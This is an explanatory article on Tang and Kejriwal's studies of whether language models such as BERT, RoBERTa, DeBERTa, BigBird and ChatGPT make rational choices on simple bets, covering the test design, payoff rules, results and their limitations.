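# Mayank Kejriwal and Zhisheng Tang on whether language models can "think in bets"

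## What thinking in bets means and how the test was built

Zhisheng Tang and Mayank Kejriwal, of the University of Southern California (USC), study whether language models choose rationally when outcomes are uncertain. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that has learned patterns from a large body of text. Tang and Kejriwal tested the models with a set of simple bets. Whether the bettor wins a diamond or loses a pen, for example, depends on a coin, a die or a playing card, and the model has to pick a side or decline the bet. "Thinking in bets" is their name for picking the option that has the best result on average.

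Kejriwal is a research associate professor of industrial and systems engineering and a principal scientist at USC's Information Sciences Institute, according to the institute's profile *Mayank Kejriwal*. Tang was his master's student when they did the work and began a PhD with him in August 2023, according to Tang's résumé (Tang, 2024). Kejriwal favors bets because they are general. He told Anderson (2023), in the USC news story *Putting the Rational Thinking Skills of Language Models to the Test*, that one can "frame most decision-making problems, at least mathematically, as a bet". He was worried because companies were rushing to build language models into their products, and many users took fluent text as a sign of humanlike thinking.

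Tang and Kejriwal first reported the experiment in an October 2022 preprint, *Can Language Representation Models Think in Bets?* (2022). They released their question files on 14 December as *Data for: Can language representation models think in bets?* (2022), by which time they had submitted the manuscript to *Royal Society Open Science*. The journal published it on 29 March 2023 as *Can language representation models think in bets?* (2023). This version drops one of the preprint's measures but keeps its question templates and scoring rules.

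Kejriwal and Tang asked whether a model can learn to rank a costly item above a cheap one, whether it can bet sensibly without having seen a bet question, and whether it bets better after training on bet questions, even when a card or a die replaces the coin. The ranking question comes first because betting on the diamond only makes sense if the chooser prefers diamonds to pens.

### Expected gain and expected utility

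The expected gain of a choice is its average payoff, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. For example, suppose a lottery ticket costs 9,000 ducats and gives an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. Its expected gain is 0.5 × 20,000 − 9,000, or 1,000 ducats, so someone who cares only about expected gain buys it.

The example is Bernoulli's, from 1738, and he used it to argue that not everyone should buy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* retells it, paying 9,000 ducats for the ticket makes sense for a rich man but not for a pauper, because each further ducat is worth less to a person who already has many. Expected utility captures this. It is also a probability-weighted average, but of how much each outcome is worth to the chooser and not of the payoffs themselves:

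EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

Here A is the act, o runs over its possible outcomes, and U(o) is the utility of each outcome. The pauper who turns down a ticket with a positive expected gain may still be maximizing expected utility. Some philosophers think expected utility theory leaves too little room for caution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rival theories, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists risk aversion among four major challenges to the view that expected utility theory covers all rational preferences.

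Refusing a favourable bet does not by itself make a model irrational, so Tang and Kejriwal end every bet question with the words "What should I do to maximize my expected gains?" Given that instruction, refusing such a bet is a wrong answer. But the test therefore measures something narrower than what most people would call rationality. Anderson describes rationality as taking on the right amount of risk for the situation, yet every bet has even odds, and no question requires weighing a long shot against a near-certainty.

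For a human comparison, Tang and Kejriwal use the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people are loss-averse. Kahneman and Tversky's theory still predicts that an ordinary person will take a bet with equal chances of winning and losing when the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss.

### How the four models answer a question

The experiment used BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and BigBird. BERT is the oldest. RoBERTa has the same structure but was trained longer and in bigger batches. DeBERTa uses separate vectors for a word's content and its relative position, and BigBird's sparser attention lets it process texts up to eight times as long. Tang and Kejriwal call all four "language representation models". They used the "base" version of each, partly because models of this family were already used in commercial products, including Google's search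 engine, and partly because GPT-3 and similar models were much less manageable. They left the bigger models for later research.

In this experiment, each of the four scores answers that someone else has written rather than writing its own.

1. The experimenters join the question to each of its three options in turn, which gives three separate passages of text.
2. The model reads each passage on its own and outputs a raw score, x, for how likely the passage is to hold the correct option.
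3. A sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−x), squeezes each raw score into the range from 0 to 1.
4. The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer.

The model scores each option separately. When it scores "I should bet on heads", its input does not include "I should not bet on either one". The scores are compared afterwards, outside the model.

A model cannot do this usefully after general training alone. It first needs fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of one task. Here, each example pairs a passage with one option and is labelled 1 if the option is correct and 0 if it is not. Tang and Kejriwal fine-tuned all four models on the 73,546 training questions of SWAG, a public set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. The resulting models, which they call the default models, correctly answered between 77 and 85 per cent of SWAG's separate validation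 questions. The default models can answer multiple-choice questions but have not been trained on any about values or bets. For other parts of the experiment, Tang and Kejriwal fine-tuned the default models again on their own questions, stopping once a model got 90 per cent right on a separate development set.

### The items and the templates

The stakes come from two lists of ordinary things that Tang and Kejriwal wrote by hand, intending anyone to see at once which list is more expensive. The training questions use fifteen costly items (such as a camera, a horse, a hotel and a supercar) and fifteen cheap ones (such as bread, a brush and a newspaper). Five of each are for development. The test questions use five more of each: car, house, diamond, aeroplane and computer on the costly side, and pen, paper, water, slipper and sock on the cheap side. Because no test item appears in the training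 questions, a model cannot score well just by learning that "camera" goes with the right answer. Tang and Kejriwal acknowledge that value depends on circumstances, but they use the term in its everyday economic sense.

Value questions ask which of two items is worth more. They come in four templates because models of this kind are known to be sensitive to wording. Two templates open with "This statement is true:" and offer three completions. For a car and a pen, the completions are that the car is more expensive, that the pen is more expensive, or that they have the same value. The other two templates ask the model to choose the more expensive item, with "the same" as a third option. Within each format, one template uses the word "expensive" and the other uses "valuable". Pairing every costly item with every cheap one gives 225 training questions and 25 test questions per template.

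Bet questions put the same items at stake. In short form, one of them runs:

- Heads, I win a diamond; tails, I lose a pen. What should I do to maximize my expected gains?
- Options: bet on heads, bet on tails, or bet on neither.

A bet's framing, which Tang and Kejriwal call its "modality", is the device that decides it: a coin, dice or cards. The two sides are even and odd in the dice framing, and red and black from a standard deck in the card framing. Each side always has a probability of one half and the items are the same, so anyone who understands the coin question should find the dice and card questions no harder.

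Each pair of items appears in four versions of the question, since either the costly item or the cheap one can be the prize and the winning side can come first or second. That makes 4 × 15 × 15 = 900 training questions and 4 × 5 × 5 = 100 test questions for each framing. The swapping is meant to stop a model from learning a fixed answer such as "heads". It works for the half of the questions in which the diamond is the prize, because the correct side is sometimes heads and sometimes tails. When the pen is the prize and the bettor could lose the diamond, the correct answer is always to bet on neither, so that answer is right for 50 of the 100 test questions.

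### The wager that the questions leave out

The best answer depends on what a bet costs, which the questions do not mention. Tang and Kejriwal assume that anyone who bets stakes some amount of money, X. They deliberately left X out of the questions because models of this kind were known to handle numbers badly, and a stated amount would have made it unclear whether a wrong answer came from poor judgement or poor arithmetic.

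With H for the value of the costly item and L for the value of the cheap one, the wager has to satisfy

L ≤ X ≤ 0.5(H − L)

Such an X exists only if the costly item is worth at least three times the cheap one. A house and a sock easily meet this condition. Suppose H is 100, L is 10 and X is 20.

The preprint's appendix gives the payoffs. The bettor hands over X at the start. If the chosen side comes up, X comes back along with whatever win or loss belongs to that side. If the other side comes up, the bettor gets nothing back. For a favourable bet, where heads wins the costly item and tails loses the cheap one, this gives:

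- Bet on heads: 0.5(H + X) + 0.5 × 0 − X = 0.5(H − X) = 40
- Bet on tails: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5(−L + X) − X = 0.5(−L − X) = −15
- Do not bet: 0

Heads is the single best answer. Betting on tails makes little sense under these rules, since even a bettor who guesses right only gets the stake back and loses a pen.

In an unfavourable bet only the cheap item can be won. Betting on the side that wins it has an expected gain of 0.5(L − X), which is −5, and betting on the side that loses the costly item comes to 0.5(−H − X), or −60. Not betting, at zero, is right. The lower limit on the wager is what secures this result: as long as X is larger than L, staking it to win the cheap item is a losing proposition. (If X exactly equals L, the bet breaks even and ties with not betting.)

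### Partial credit

Taking the top-scoring option as the model's answer treats every option but the best one as equally wrong. Tang and Kejriwal wanted to know whether a model that missed the best option at least avoided the bad ones, so they added a second method, the threshold method, which counts every option that scores above a cut-off as chosen. The model can then choose any combination of the three options, including none or all of them, which makes eight possible answers. They set the cut-off for each model by trying values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 on the development questions and keeping the one that worked best.

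They then marked those answers by three standards:

- **Strict:** only the best option, chosen alone, is correct.
- **Positive gain:** the chosen options must together have an expected gain above zero. This standard leaves out the unfavourable bets, where no answer could pass.
- **Non-negative gain:** an expected gain of zero is also good enough, so declining to bet always passes.

Under the last two standards, an empty answer fails, and so does a contradictory one such as "bet on heads" together with "do not bet". Choosing both heads and tails is allowed. Tang and Kejriwal treat it as splitting the wager, which for the favourable bet above gives an expected gain of 12.5, the average of 40 and −15. This hedge is the only answer short of the best with a positive expected gain, because every single option other than the best has an expected gain of zero or less. The upper limit on the wager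 matters here because a larger X would make the hedge's expected gain negative.

Random guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time when only the top-scoring option counts. Under the threshold method, it would be right 12.5 per cent of the time by the strict standard and 25 per cent by each of the other standards.

### Two accounts of what a bet pays

The payoff rule in the body does not match the formulas in the appendix. In the body, Tang and Kejriwal write that the win or loss attached to whichever side comes up happens unless the model chose not to bet. Under that rule, the choice of side decides only whether the bettor gets the wager back. In the appendix formulas, a bettor on heads who sees tails loses the wager but keeps the pen.

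Neither version of the paper includes a calculation of what follows from the difference, so the one here is this reference's own. Under the rule in the body, a bettor on heads in the favourable bet gains 100 if heads comes up and loses 30 (the pen, worth 10, and the wager of 20) if tails does, for an average gain of 35. A bettor on tails gains a net 80 if heads comes up (100 minus the wager) and loses only the pen if tails does, which also averages 35. In general, both bets average 0.5(H − L − X), so there is no single best answer.

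| Answer | Favourable bet, appendix formulas | Favourable bet, rule in the body | Unfavourable bet, appendix formulas | Unfavourable bet, rule in the body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the side that wins an item | 40 | 35 | −5 | −55 |
| Bet on the side that loses an item | −15 | 35 | −60 | −55 |
| Do not bet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tang and Kejriwal almost certainly marked the answers using the formulas in the appendix. Under those formulas, two of the eight possible answers to a favourable bet have a positive gain, which matches the 25 per cent they report for random guessing. Under the rule in the body of the paper, it would be three of eight, or 37.5 per cent. The paragraph in the body is probably just loosely worded, and the answer key is probably what they intended.

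The model, however, was given only the question, without the paragraph or the appendix. The question left out the wager and did not explain what choosing a side does. Most people would probably take "bet on heads" to mean trying to win the diamond, and the answer key is fair on that reading. But that reading depends on a convention about betting. A reader who took the question literally would assume that the coin alone decides who gets what, and would have no reason to prefer heads.

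This affects some wrong answers more than others. Turning down a favourable bet or accepting an unfavourable one is a mistake on either account. Picking the wrong side of a favourable bet is a mistake only under the appendix formulas, and calling it irrational assumes that the model had some way of knowing the convention. A model fine-tuned on 900 bet questions could learn it from the correct answers supplied with them. Without those answers, a default model that picks tails may have failed to weigh gains against losses, or it may not have known the rule that makes tails the worse choice.

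## The experiment on four models and what its results show

### Telling costly items from cheap ones

Before introducing bets, Tang and Kejriwal tested whether the models could rank a costly item above a cheap one. The default models, which had only general commonsense training, mostly could not. Each of the four models answered 25 test questions in each of the four templates, and the sixteen scores ranged from 0 to 68 per cent. Only four scores were significantly better than the 33 per cent expected from guessing, and three of those were BERT's.

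Some of these scores are too low to be guesses. On the two templates that begin "This statement is true:", BigBird scored 0 and 4 per cent and DeBERTa 4 and 8 per cent. Random guessing would get all 25 questions wrong about once in 25,000 attempts. Tang and Kejriwal tested only whether scores were above chance, so they count these results as no better than random. More likely, BigBird consistently chose a wrong completion, such as one that gave both items the same value. On the templates about choosing the more expensive or more valuable item, the same two models scored between 40 and 52 per cent.

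Fine-tuning on 225 value questions in the matching template raised every model's score to between 92 and 100 per cent. Tang and Kejriwal think the models could already tell the items apart and mainly learned the format, since the training set was small and did not contain the test items, but they admit this is hard to prove. The threshold method, which counts every option above a cut-off as chosen, gave weaker results. On the "This statement is true:" templates, the fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa did not significantly beat the 62.5 per cent expected from guessing under the loosest marking standard.

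For the journal article, Tang and Kejriwal added a much simpler model, FastText, as a baseline. FastText represents each word or word fragment as a vector, a fixed list of numbers learned from a large collection of web text. They averaged the word vectors in each passage, which consisted of a question and one of its options, then trained a basic statistical classifier to separate the correct passages from the incorrect ones. The classifier scored 100 per cent on both "choose" templates, but 32 and 28 per cent on the other two.

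The low scores arise because "Car is more expensive than pen" and "pen is more expensive than car" contain the same words, so their averages are identical and the classifier cannot separate them. Tang and Kejriwal attribute the perfect scores to a superficial pattern, since the right item appears twice in "From car and pen, choose an item that is more expensive: car". But the pen also appears twice in the passage that offers it as the answer, so the classifier could use repetition to rule out "the same" but not to choose between the car and the pen. For that it has to distinguish words for expensive items from words for cheap ones, and it did so for items it had not been trained on.

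Word vectors carry this kind of information. *Semantic projection* (2018) describes drawing a line from the vector for "small" to the vector for "big" and seeing where the names of animals fall along it. The positions predict human judgements of the animals' sizes, and the method also works for other features, such as how dangerous the animals are. A similar method could probably recover price.

A perfect score on a "choose" template therefore shows only that a model links certain words with expense. The scores of 92 to 100 per cent on the "This statement is true:" templates are better evidence, because those questions depend on word order. This difference matters for the betting tests because the only value-trained models Tang and Kejriwal used there were ones they had fine-tuned on a "choose" template.

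### What a model can score without weighing a bet

Tang and Kejriwal compare each bet score with 33 per cent, the expected score from picking one of the three options at random. This baseline is low because the three answers are not equally common. Of the 100 test questions in each framing, "do not bet" is right for 50 and each side is right for 25. The table gives this reference's own calculation of the percentage that some fixed ways of answering would score.

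| Way of answering | Best option only | Positive gain | Non-negative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always decline | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Always name the same side | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Decline unfavourable bets, otherwise always name the same side | 75 | 50 | 75 |
| Always choose both sides | 0 | 100 | 50 |

The last row is possible only under the threshold method. A model can score 100 per cent on either of the more lenient standards without reading the question, by always declining (for non-negative gain) or always hedging (for positive gain).

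Tang and Kejriwal trained FastText on each of the three framings and tested it on all three, and it scored exactly 50 per cent in all nine cases. They found that it had declined every bet, and noted that declining is right for 50 per cent of the questions. FastText could hardly have done better, because the four versions of a question about a diamond and a pen contain the same words in a different order. Their averages are therefore the same, so FastText has to give all four the same answer, and the most common answer is the best one available. Tang and Kejriwal still kept 33 per cent as the yardstick for the other models.

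Earlier work suggested that models of this family favour certain answers regardless of the question. Shen and Kejriwal (2022), in *Understanding Prior Bias and Choice Paralysis in Transformer-based Language Representation Models*, tested a multiple-choice system built on RoBERTa. In one test they deleted the question and left only the options, and in another they swapped in an unrelated question. An unbiased system should then choose at random, but theirs showed a significant preference for some options over others, which they call "prior bias".

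### Betting without training on bets

The second research question was whether a model can bet sensibly without being trained on bet questions. Tang and Kejriwal tested the four default models and the four value-trained ones in all three framings. The 24 scores ranged from 25 to 52 per cent.

Kejriwal and Tang concluded that the models, with few exceptions, could not bet any better than random guessing. Their own table fits this conclusion poorly, since it marks 14 of the 24 scores as significantly above 33 per cent. The conflict disappears when the scores are compared with the 50 per cent a model would get by always declining. Only the value-trained BERT's 52 per cent on dice is higher, by two questions. Nine of the 24 scores are exactly 25 or 50 per cent. The value-trained BERT scored 50, 52 and 50 per cent across the three framings, about what it would get by always declining, while the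 value-trained RoBERTa scored 25, 25 and 32 per cent, close to the result of always naming one side. The finding that untrained models cannot bet is therefore stronger than the published significance tests suggest.

Learning which items are valuable did not help overall, as the default and value-trained groups both average just under 40 per cent. Individual models' scores changed a lot, though. On dice, BERT rose from 25 to 52 per cent after value training, while RoBERTa fell from 47 to 25. A model that swapped one habitual answer for another would show changes of about this size. Tang and Kejriwal suggest that the models may have failed to parse an unfamiliar kind of question. The models may also have lacked the betting convention that the answer key assumes.

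The threshold method gave even lower scores. The default models scored zero in 35 of 36 combinations of model, framing and marking standard, which is well below guessing. They probably tended to rate all three options on the same side of the cut-off, which made the answer empty or contradictory. The best result came from the value-trained BigBird on cards, with 25 per cent by the strict standard, 0 for positive gain and 52 for non-negative gain. Tang and Kejriwal take the 52 as a sign that avoiding a loss may be easier for the models than finding a gain. But a model that declined half of the bets at random, and gave no valid answer to the rest, would score about 25, 0 and 50 on the same three standards.

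### Judging bets by the model's own valuations

A model can bet badly because it misjudges what things are worth. If it ranks a pen above an aeroplane, betting on the side that wins the pen is reasonable given that ranking. In the preprint, Tang and Kejriwal therefore introduced belief conditioned accuracy, which scores each bet against the model's own answer to the matching value question. If odd valuations were causing the bad bets, scores on this measure should be higher than ordinary accuracy.

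For the default models, belief conditioned accuracy averaged 38 per cent, against 40 per cent for ordinary accuracy. Belief conditioned accuracy was higher in only two of the twelve cases, DeBERTa on coins (53 against 49) and BigBird on coins (39 against 35). For BERT on cards it was much lower, 27 against 42. Tang and Kejriwal concluded that the models could not make a rational bet even by their own valuations.

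The measure could be informative only for the default models. The value-trained models answered every matching value question as Tang and Kejriwal would have, so the two kinds of accuracy are identical for those models. It is doubtful that the default models had stable valuations, since DeBERTa picked the costly item 4 per cent of the time in one template and 48 per cent in another. Tang and Kejriwal expected the two kinds of accuracy to differ when the items are closer in value, such as a silver ring and a platinum ring, but they did not test this.

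The journal article does not report belief conditioned accuracy, but one such figure seems to have been left in its text. The text gives 53 per cent as the best score without bet training, while the highest figure in the article's table is 52. The 53 matches DeBERTa's belief conditioned score on coins in the preprint.

### Betting after training on bets

For the third research question, Tang and Kejriwal fine-tuned each model on 900 bet questions in a single framing and then tested it on all three framings. On new items in the same framing, the models scored between 85 and 100 per cent, with an average of 96. None of the fixed ways of answering scores close to that. The models had learned both when to decline and which side to take within a single framing.

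The average fell from 96 per cent to 72 per cent in the cross-framing tests. (Both averages are calculated from the exact scores in the preprint's appendix.) Tang and Kejriwal report a relative fall of about 25 per cent, which is equal to 24 percentage points. They describe the remaining accuracy as "well above random" and call it especially striking compared with the results without bet training. The figures here give the percentage of test items answered correctly in four of the six cross-framing combinations.

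| Trained on → tested on | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | BigBird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin → dice | 50 | 42 | 67 | 97 |
| Coin → card | 82 | 72 | 95 | 59 |
| Card → coin | 76 | 75 | 88 | 56 |
| Dice → coin | 69 | 73 | 83 | 50 |

Results varied widely around the average. When trained on coins and tested on dice, BigBird kept almost all of its accuracy, while RoBERTa scored lower than it would have by always declining. BigBird did badly in the other three rows. DeBERTa was the best overall, averaging 81 per cent across its six cross-framing tests, but it scored only 58 per cent when trained on dice and tested on cards. No framing stood out as the best to train on. Tang and Kejriwal had expected the more recent models to do better. Because those models did not do so consistently, the researchers suggest that performance may depend on the basic structure all four models share, though four models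 are limited evidence for this.

### How much of this is generalization

The preprint also gives 24 cross-framing scores on the 900 questions built from the training items, where only the framing is new. Eleven of these scores round to 50 or 75 per cent. For coins to dice, the four models scored 50, 50, 75 and 100. With 900 questions per score, this pattern is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The models seem to have been getting whole blocks of questions right or wrong together.

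The pattern is less clear on the test items. Eight of the 24 cross-framing scores are within two points of 50 or 75 per cent, and only seven are higher than 77, four of them DeBERTa's.

A model could score 75 per cent by declining every unfavourable bet and naming the same side in all the others. This would be a partial success, because the model would have to distinguish bets where the costly item is the prize from those where it is the possible loss, even though it would not have to identify the winning side. A model could also score 75 per cent by answering correctly whenever the winning side comes first in the question and declining whenever it comes second.

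When Tang and Kejriwal split the results by type of bet, they found that the models did better, and generalized better, on the unfavourable ones. They took this as support for the idea that models are better at avoiding losses, but warned that a model "might also be overfitting" by choosing "do not bet" whenever it recognizes the type. Overfitting means learning a quirk of the training questions that does not reflect the underlying task. Always giving the same answer would not work on favourable bets, because the correct side to bet on changes from question to question.

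When the framing changed, strict accuracy fell by more than 40 per cent on average, and accuracy for non-negative gain fell by less. Tang and Kejriwal conclude that the models find it easier to choose an option that avoids an expected loss than to find the best bet. They may be right, but the threshold results do not settle this, because declining always meets the non-negative standard, so a model that declines too often will appear good at avoiding losses. BigBird, trained on coins and tested on cards, scored close to zero for positive gain but stayed significantly above chance for non-negative gain, as a model would if it declined nearly every bet.

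BERT's results are harder to explain that way. Trained on cards and tested on coins, it too scored close to zero for positive gain, yet it got 76 per cent right when its top-scoring option counted as the answer. At most 50 of those 76 correct answers can be for unfavourable bets, so it must have answered correctly on at least 26 favourable ones. The cut-off seems to have excluded some correct answers as well as wrong ones.

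Only the models' answers to individual questions would show which of these patterns occurred. The dataset that Tang and Kejriwal released does not include those answers.

The claim of generalization "well above random" deserves less weight until someone reruns the tests. Most of the cross-framing scores are higher than a model would get by always declining, and a few, such as DeBERTa's 95 per cent from coins to cards, are too high for any of the shortcuts described here to explain. But a model could close much of the gap between 33 and 72 per cent by declining the right bets and guessing at the rest.

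In the preprint's abstract, Tang and Kejriwal wrote that a model is "only able" to think in bets once it has trained on bet questions built in the same way. They dropped the "only" from the journal abstract, which makes the result sound more successful, but they still wrote in the article's conclusion that the models can only make bets after such training. The evidence for the "only" is good, because without bet training no model did noticeably better than it would have by declining every time.

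### What the experiment left out

Tang and Kejriwal acknowledge that the test was narrow. It used three framings and short lists of items, and every bet had two outcomes with equal odds. Because the odds never changed, a model could get a perfect score without weighing probabilities. The items were also at the extremes of value, and a model that can tell a house from a sock may still struggle when the prize is worth only a little more than the possible loss. Tang and Kejriwal suggest testing items on a finer scale of value, unequal odds, and bets on more than two items.

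They also left open whether any method of fine-tuning could teach a model to bet in every framing. Real decisions are rarely worded like the examples a model was trained on, so Kejriwal and Tang argue that a usable system would need decision-making as a fundamental capability. They thought chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers, might improve the results, but they did not try it.

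The last limitation Kejriwal and Tang list is that, unlike ChatGPT, none of the four models writes its own answers. Models have changed a great deal since. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 took 99 per cent of gambles with a higher expected value than a sure alternative, and 3 per cent of those with a lower one.

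## Conversations with ChatGPT about bets and preferences

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, can give reasons for its answers, unlike the four models in the bet experiment. In *A Pilot Evaluation of ChatGPT and DALL-E 2*, Tang and Kejriwal (2023) gave ChatGPT 17 prompts about bets and preferences. The rest of the study tested how well an image generator follows spatial instructions. They ran each ChatGPT test in a single short session, usually a few prompts in a row, and judged the answers by reading them. Because this was a pilot, they reported no statistics on ChatGPT's performance. The results describe a chatbot from early 2023, several generations behind current models.

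Tang and Kejriwal argue that researchers should evaluate such models as "cognitive machines", giving them systematic tests without knowing beforehand how they will do, as psychologists do with people and animals. They do not claim that the models are cognitive machines. People disagree about whether the models reason like humans, and a researcher who expects a particular answer can easily find prompts that support it. Tang and Kejriwal therefore wrote their prompts in plain language, without trying to trick ChatGPT, and did not adjust them to provoke mistakes.

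### The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms

In the bet experiment, the right answer depended on what the items were worth. Researchers can also check whether a chooser is rational without knowing what anything is worth. In 1947, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences meet four conditions, called axioms, the agent acts as if it were maximizing expected utility. The axioms concern only whether the preferences are consistent with one another. Tang and Kejriwal tested two of them.

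Write L ⪯ M to mean that the agent likes M at least as much as L. Transitivity then says:

If C ⪯ B and B ⪯ A, then C ⪯ A.

Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water should also prefer tea to water.

Independence concerns lotteries, meaning options with uncertain outcomes. For any lotteries L, M and N, and any probability p above zero:

L ⪯ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ⪯ pM + (1 − p)N

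The expression pL + (1 − p)N stands for a gamble that gives L with probability p and N otherwise. Mixing the same N into both options, in the same proportion, should not change which one the agent prefers.

The other two axioms are continuity and completeness. Continuity rules out outcomes so good or bad that no probability could offset them. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two options, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Decision Theory*, many hold that rationality does not require this.

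### Independence and transitivity

In the independence test, the user said they preferred a watch to an egg and asked which of two bets to take. One gave an even chance of a watch or a computer, and the other gave an even chance of an egg or a computer. ChatGPT recommended the bet with the watch. When the user claimed to prefer the egg, it recommended the other bet, so it was following the stated preference and not the items' usual prices.

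The transitivity test uses three bets, each with a 50 per cent chance of winning a computer. In one prompt, the other possible prize is a car in bet A, a TV in bet B and an egg in bet C. The user prefers A to B and B to C, and asks about A and C. ChatGPT answered that the user has no preference between them because both offer the same chance of a computer. It reached the same conclusion when the other prizes were a watch, an egg and a TV, in that order of preference.

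Tang and Kejriwal count both answers as violations of transitivity. The answer about the car looks more like a violation of independence, the axiom that an outcome shared by two bets should not affect the preference between them. ChatGPT correctly inferred that the user would rather win the car than the TV or the egg, but then treated the shared computer as a reason for indifference. It had handled a shared computer correctly in the previous test. Three bets with no outcomes in common would have tested transitivity more cleanly.

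### A watch against an egg

The coin test is closer to the earlier bet questions. Tang and Kejriwal first asked whether a watch usually costs more than an egg, and ChatGPT answered that it usually does. They then described a fair coin toss in which the user wins a watch on heads and loses an egg on tails. In three separate prompts, they asked whether betting on heads, betting on tails or not betting would maximize expected gains. ChatGPT advised against both bets and in favour of not betting. It said the user would "break even" because winning the watch and losing the egg are equally likely.

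A bet with equal chances of winning the watch and losing the egg breaks even only if the two are worth the same. If W is the value of the watch and E the value of the egg, the expected gain is 0.5W − 0.5E. In the answer against betting, ChatGPT also contradicts itself by predicting both an expected loss and breaking even.

Tang and Kejriwal marked all three decisions as wrong. Turning down tails is harder to fault, since it was correct under the answer key of their earlier experiment. ChatGPT's answer about tails also refers to losing a watch and winning an egg, so it may have read "betting on tails" as taking the opposite side of the whole bet. Anyone should refuse that bet, though not because it breaks even. The three answers also came from one session, so ChatGPT's input for the later answers included the earlier ones, and all three may reflect a single mistake.

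In the next test, the user chooses between this bet and its reverse, in which heads wins an egg and tails loses a watch. ChatGPT answered that the two bets have the same expected value. When Tang and Kejriwal replaced the watch with $100 and the egg with $1, ChatGPT calculated expected values of $49.50 and −$49.50 and chose correctly. It also chose correctly with the original items once the user said they preferred the watch, and it switched bets when the user claimed to prefer the egg.

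ChatGPT could rank the items when asked, and it could use a ranking given in the prompt, but in these prompts it failed to produce a ranking and then use it. The pilot later appeared in *Evaluating deep generative models on cognitive tasks* (Tang and Kejriwal, 2023), published in the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence*. Tang and Kejriwal suggest that ChatGPT failed because the training text probably contains many problems about money and fewer about everyday items. They consider this a serious problem for practical use, because people often make decisions about objects.

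### Unequal odds, the sure-thing principle and nested bets

After the bets with even odds, Tang and Kejriwal tried unequal odds, using a die. The user gets a watch on a one and gives up an egg on anything else. The expected gain is W/6 − 5E/6, which is positive if a watch is worth more than five eggs. ChatGPT got both probabilities right and advised rolling the die, but it also concluded that giving away an egg has the higher expected value because it happens more often. Tang and Kejriwal call this result ambiguous, since the advice is partly right and the reasoning is wrong.

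They then turned to the sure-thing principle, which the statistician Leonard Savage set out in 1954. If a person would prefer one option on learning that some event had happened, and would also prefer it on learning that the event had not happened, then the person should prefer it without knowing either way. One consequence is that an outcome two options share should not affect the choice between them. The prompt with everyday items uses four bets:

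| Bet | 60 per cent chance | 10 per cent chance | 30 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | car | coffee | egg |
| B | computer | nothing | egg |
| C | car | coffee | diamond |
| D | computer | nothing | diamond |

The user prefers A to B and asks about C and D. A and B both give an egg 30 per cent of the time, so the preference for A must come from the other 70 per cent. That part is unchanged in C and D, so the user should prefer C. ChatGPT answered that it depends on whether the user values diamonds more than cars or computers. In a version with dollar amounts, it concluded that a user who values C more would prefer D.

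Tang and Kejriwal present the principle as going beyond the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. But when the probabilities are known, as they are here, the right answer also follows from the independence axiom, with the egg and then the diamond as N. So the only evidence that ChatGPT respected independence comes from the two easiest prompts that tested it.

The last two prompts were the most complicated, and ChatGPT got both right. One compares two bets with three outcomes each:

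- 50 per cent chance to win $1,000, 30 per cent to lose $500, 20 per cent to lose $100: 500 − 150 − 20 = $330
- 50 per cent chance to win $2,000, 40 per cent to lose $500, 10 per cent to win $300: 1,000 − 200 + 30 = $830

The other includes a nested bet, which has another bet as one of its outcomes. The user has an even chance of winning $1,000 or entering a second bet, in which they are equally likely to win or lose $100. The second bet is worth nothing on average, so the whole bet is worth $500. The alternative, an even chance of winning $1,000 or losing $300, is worth $350. ChatGPT calculated both figures correctly, but it wrote that the user enters the second bet after winning the first, when the user enters it only if they don't win the $1,000.

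Tang and Kejriwal found it somewhat surprising that ChatGPT solved these bets after failing simpler problems, and they describe its outputs as generally unpredictable. Much of this pattern disappears when problems about money are considered separately from problems about objects. Both complicated bets were in dollars, while most of the failures involved objects. ChatGPT chose correctly whenever it calculated expected values from dollar amounts. Its one failure with dollars was on the sure-thing prompt, where it did not calculate the expected values ($900 for C and $630 for D).

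### The user's preferences and the model's own

Eight of the 17 prompts tell ChatGPT what the user prefers, including every prompt on transitivity, independence and the sure-thing principle. These prompts test whether ChatGPT can work out what someone else should choose. A model could do this perfectly and still be inconsistent in its own choices. To test whether ChatGPT's own preferences are transitive, one could have it choose between A and B, B and C, and A and C in separate sessions, without telling it what the user prefers, and then look for a cycle. The pilot comes closest to testing ChatGPT's own preferences when it offers a choice between the watch bet and its reverse. ChatGPT treated the two as equal, which conflicts with its answer that a watch usually costs more.

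The abstract's claim that "many of its decisions violate at least one of the axioms" is therefore too strong. Refusing the coin bet violates no axiom in itself. As in the earlier experiment, the refusal was a mistake only because the user had asked to maximize expected gains.

So few prompts also can't establish an error rate. ChatGPT chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A model that got half of all transitivity questions right would fail two out of two a quarter of the time. Tang and Kejriwal agree that only a large set of neutrally worded prompts could settle the matter. For the journal version, they fixed grammatical errors such as "a egg" and reran the corrected prompts. They found the responses "largely consistent" but gave no counts.

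A larger study would also need a way to grade the answers. Tang and Kejriwal point out that an answer key can't list everything a model might write and may omit a reasonable answer. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem, but a model can pick the right option for the wrong reason. A grader who looked only at ChatGPT's advice to roll the die would have marked it correct and missed the flawed reasoning. Grading the reasoning takes judgement, however. Tang and Kejriwal had an independent person check their grading of the images, but report no such check for the conversations.

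### Later work on biases and uncertainty

Tang and Kejriwal later reviewed other researchers' work on whether language models share human biases. Their review, *Humanlike Cognitive Patterns as Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (2024), included only studies that used established psychological tests, or variants of them, and had human results for comparison. Its six studies on decision-making mostly tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released between 2020 and 2023.

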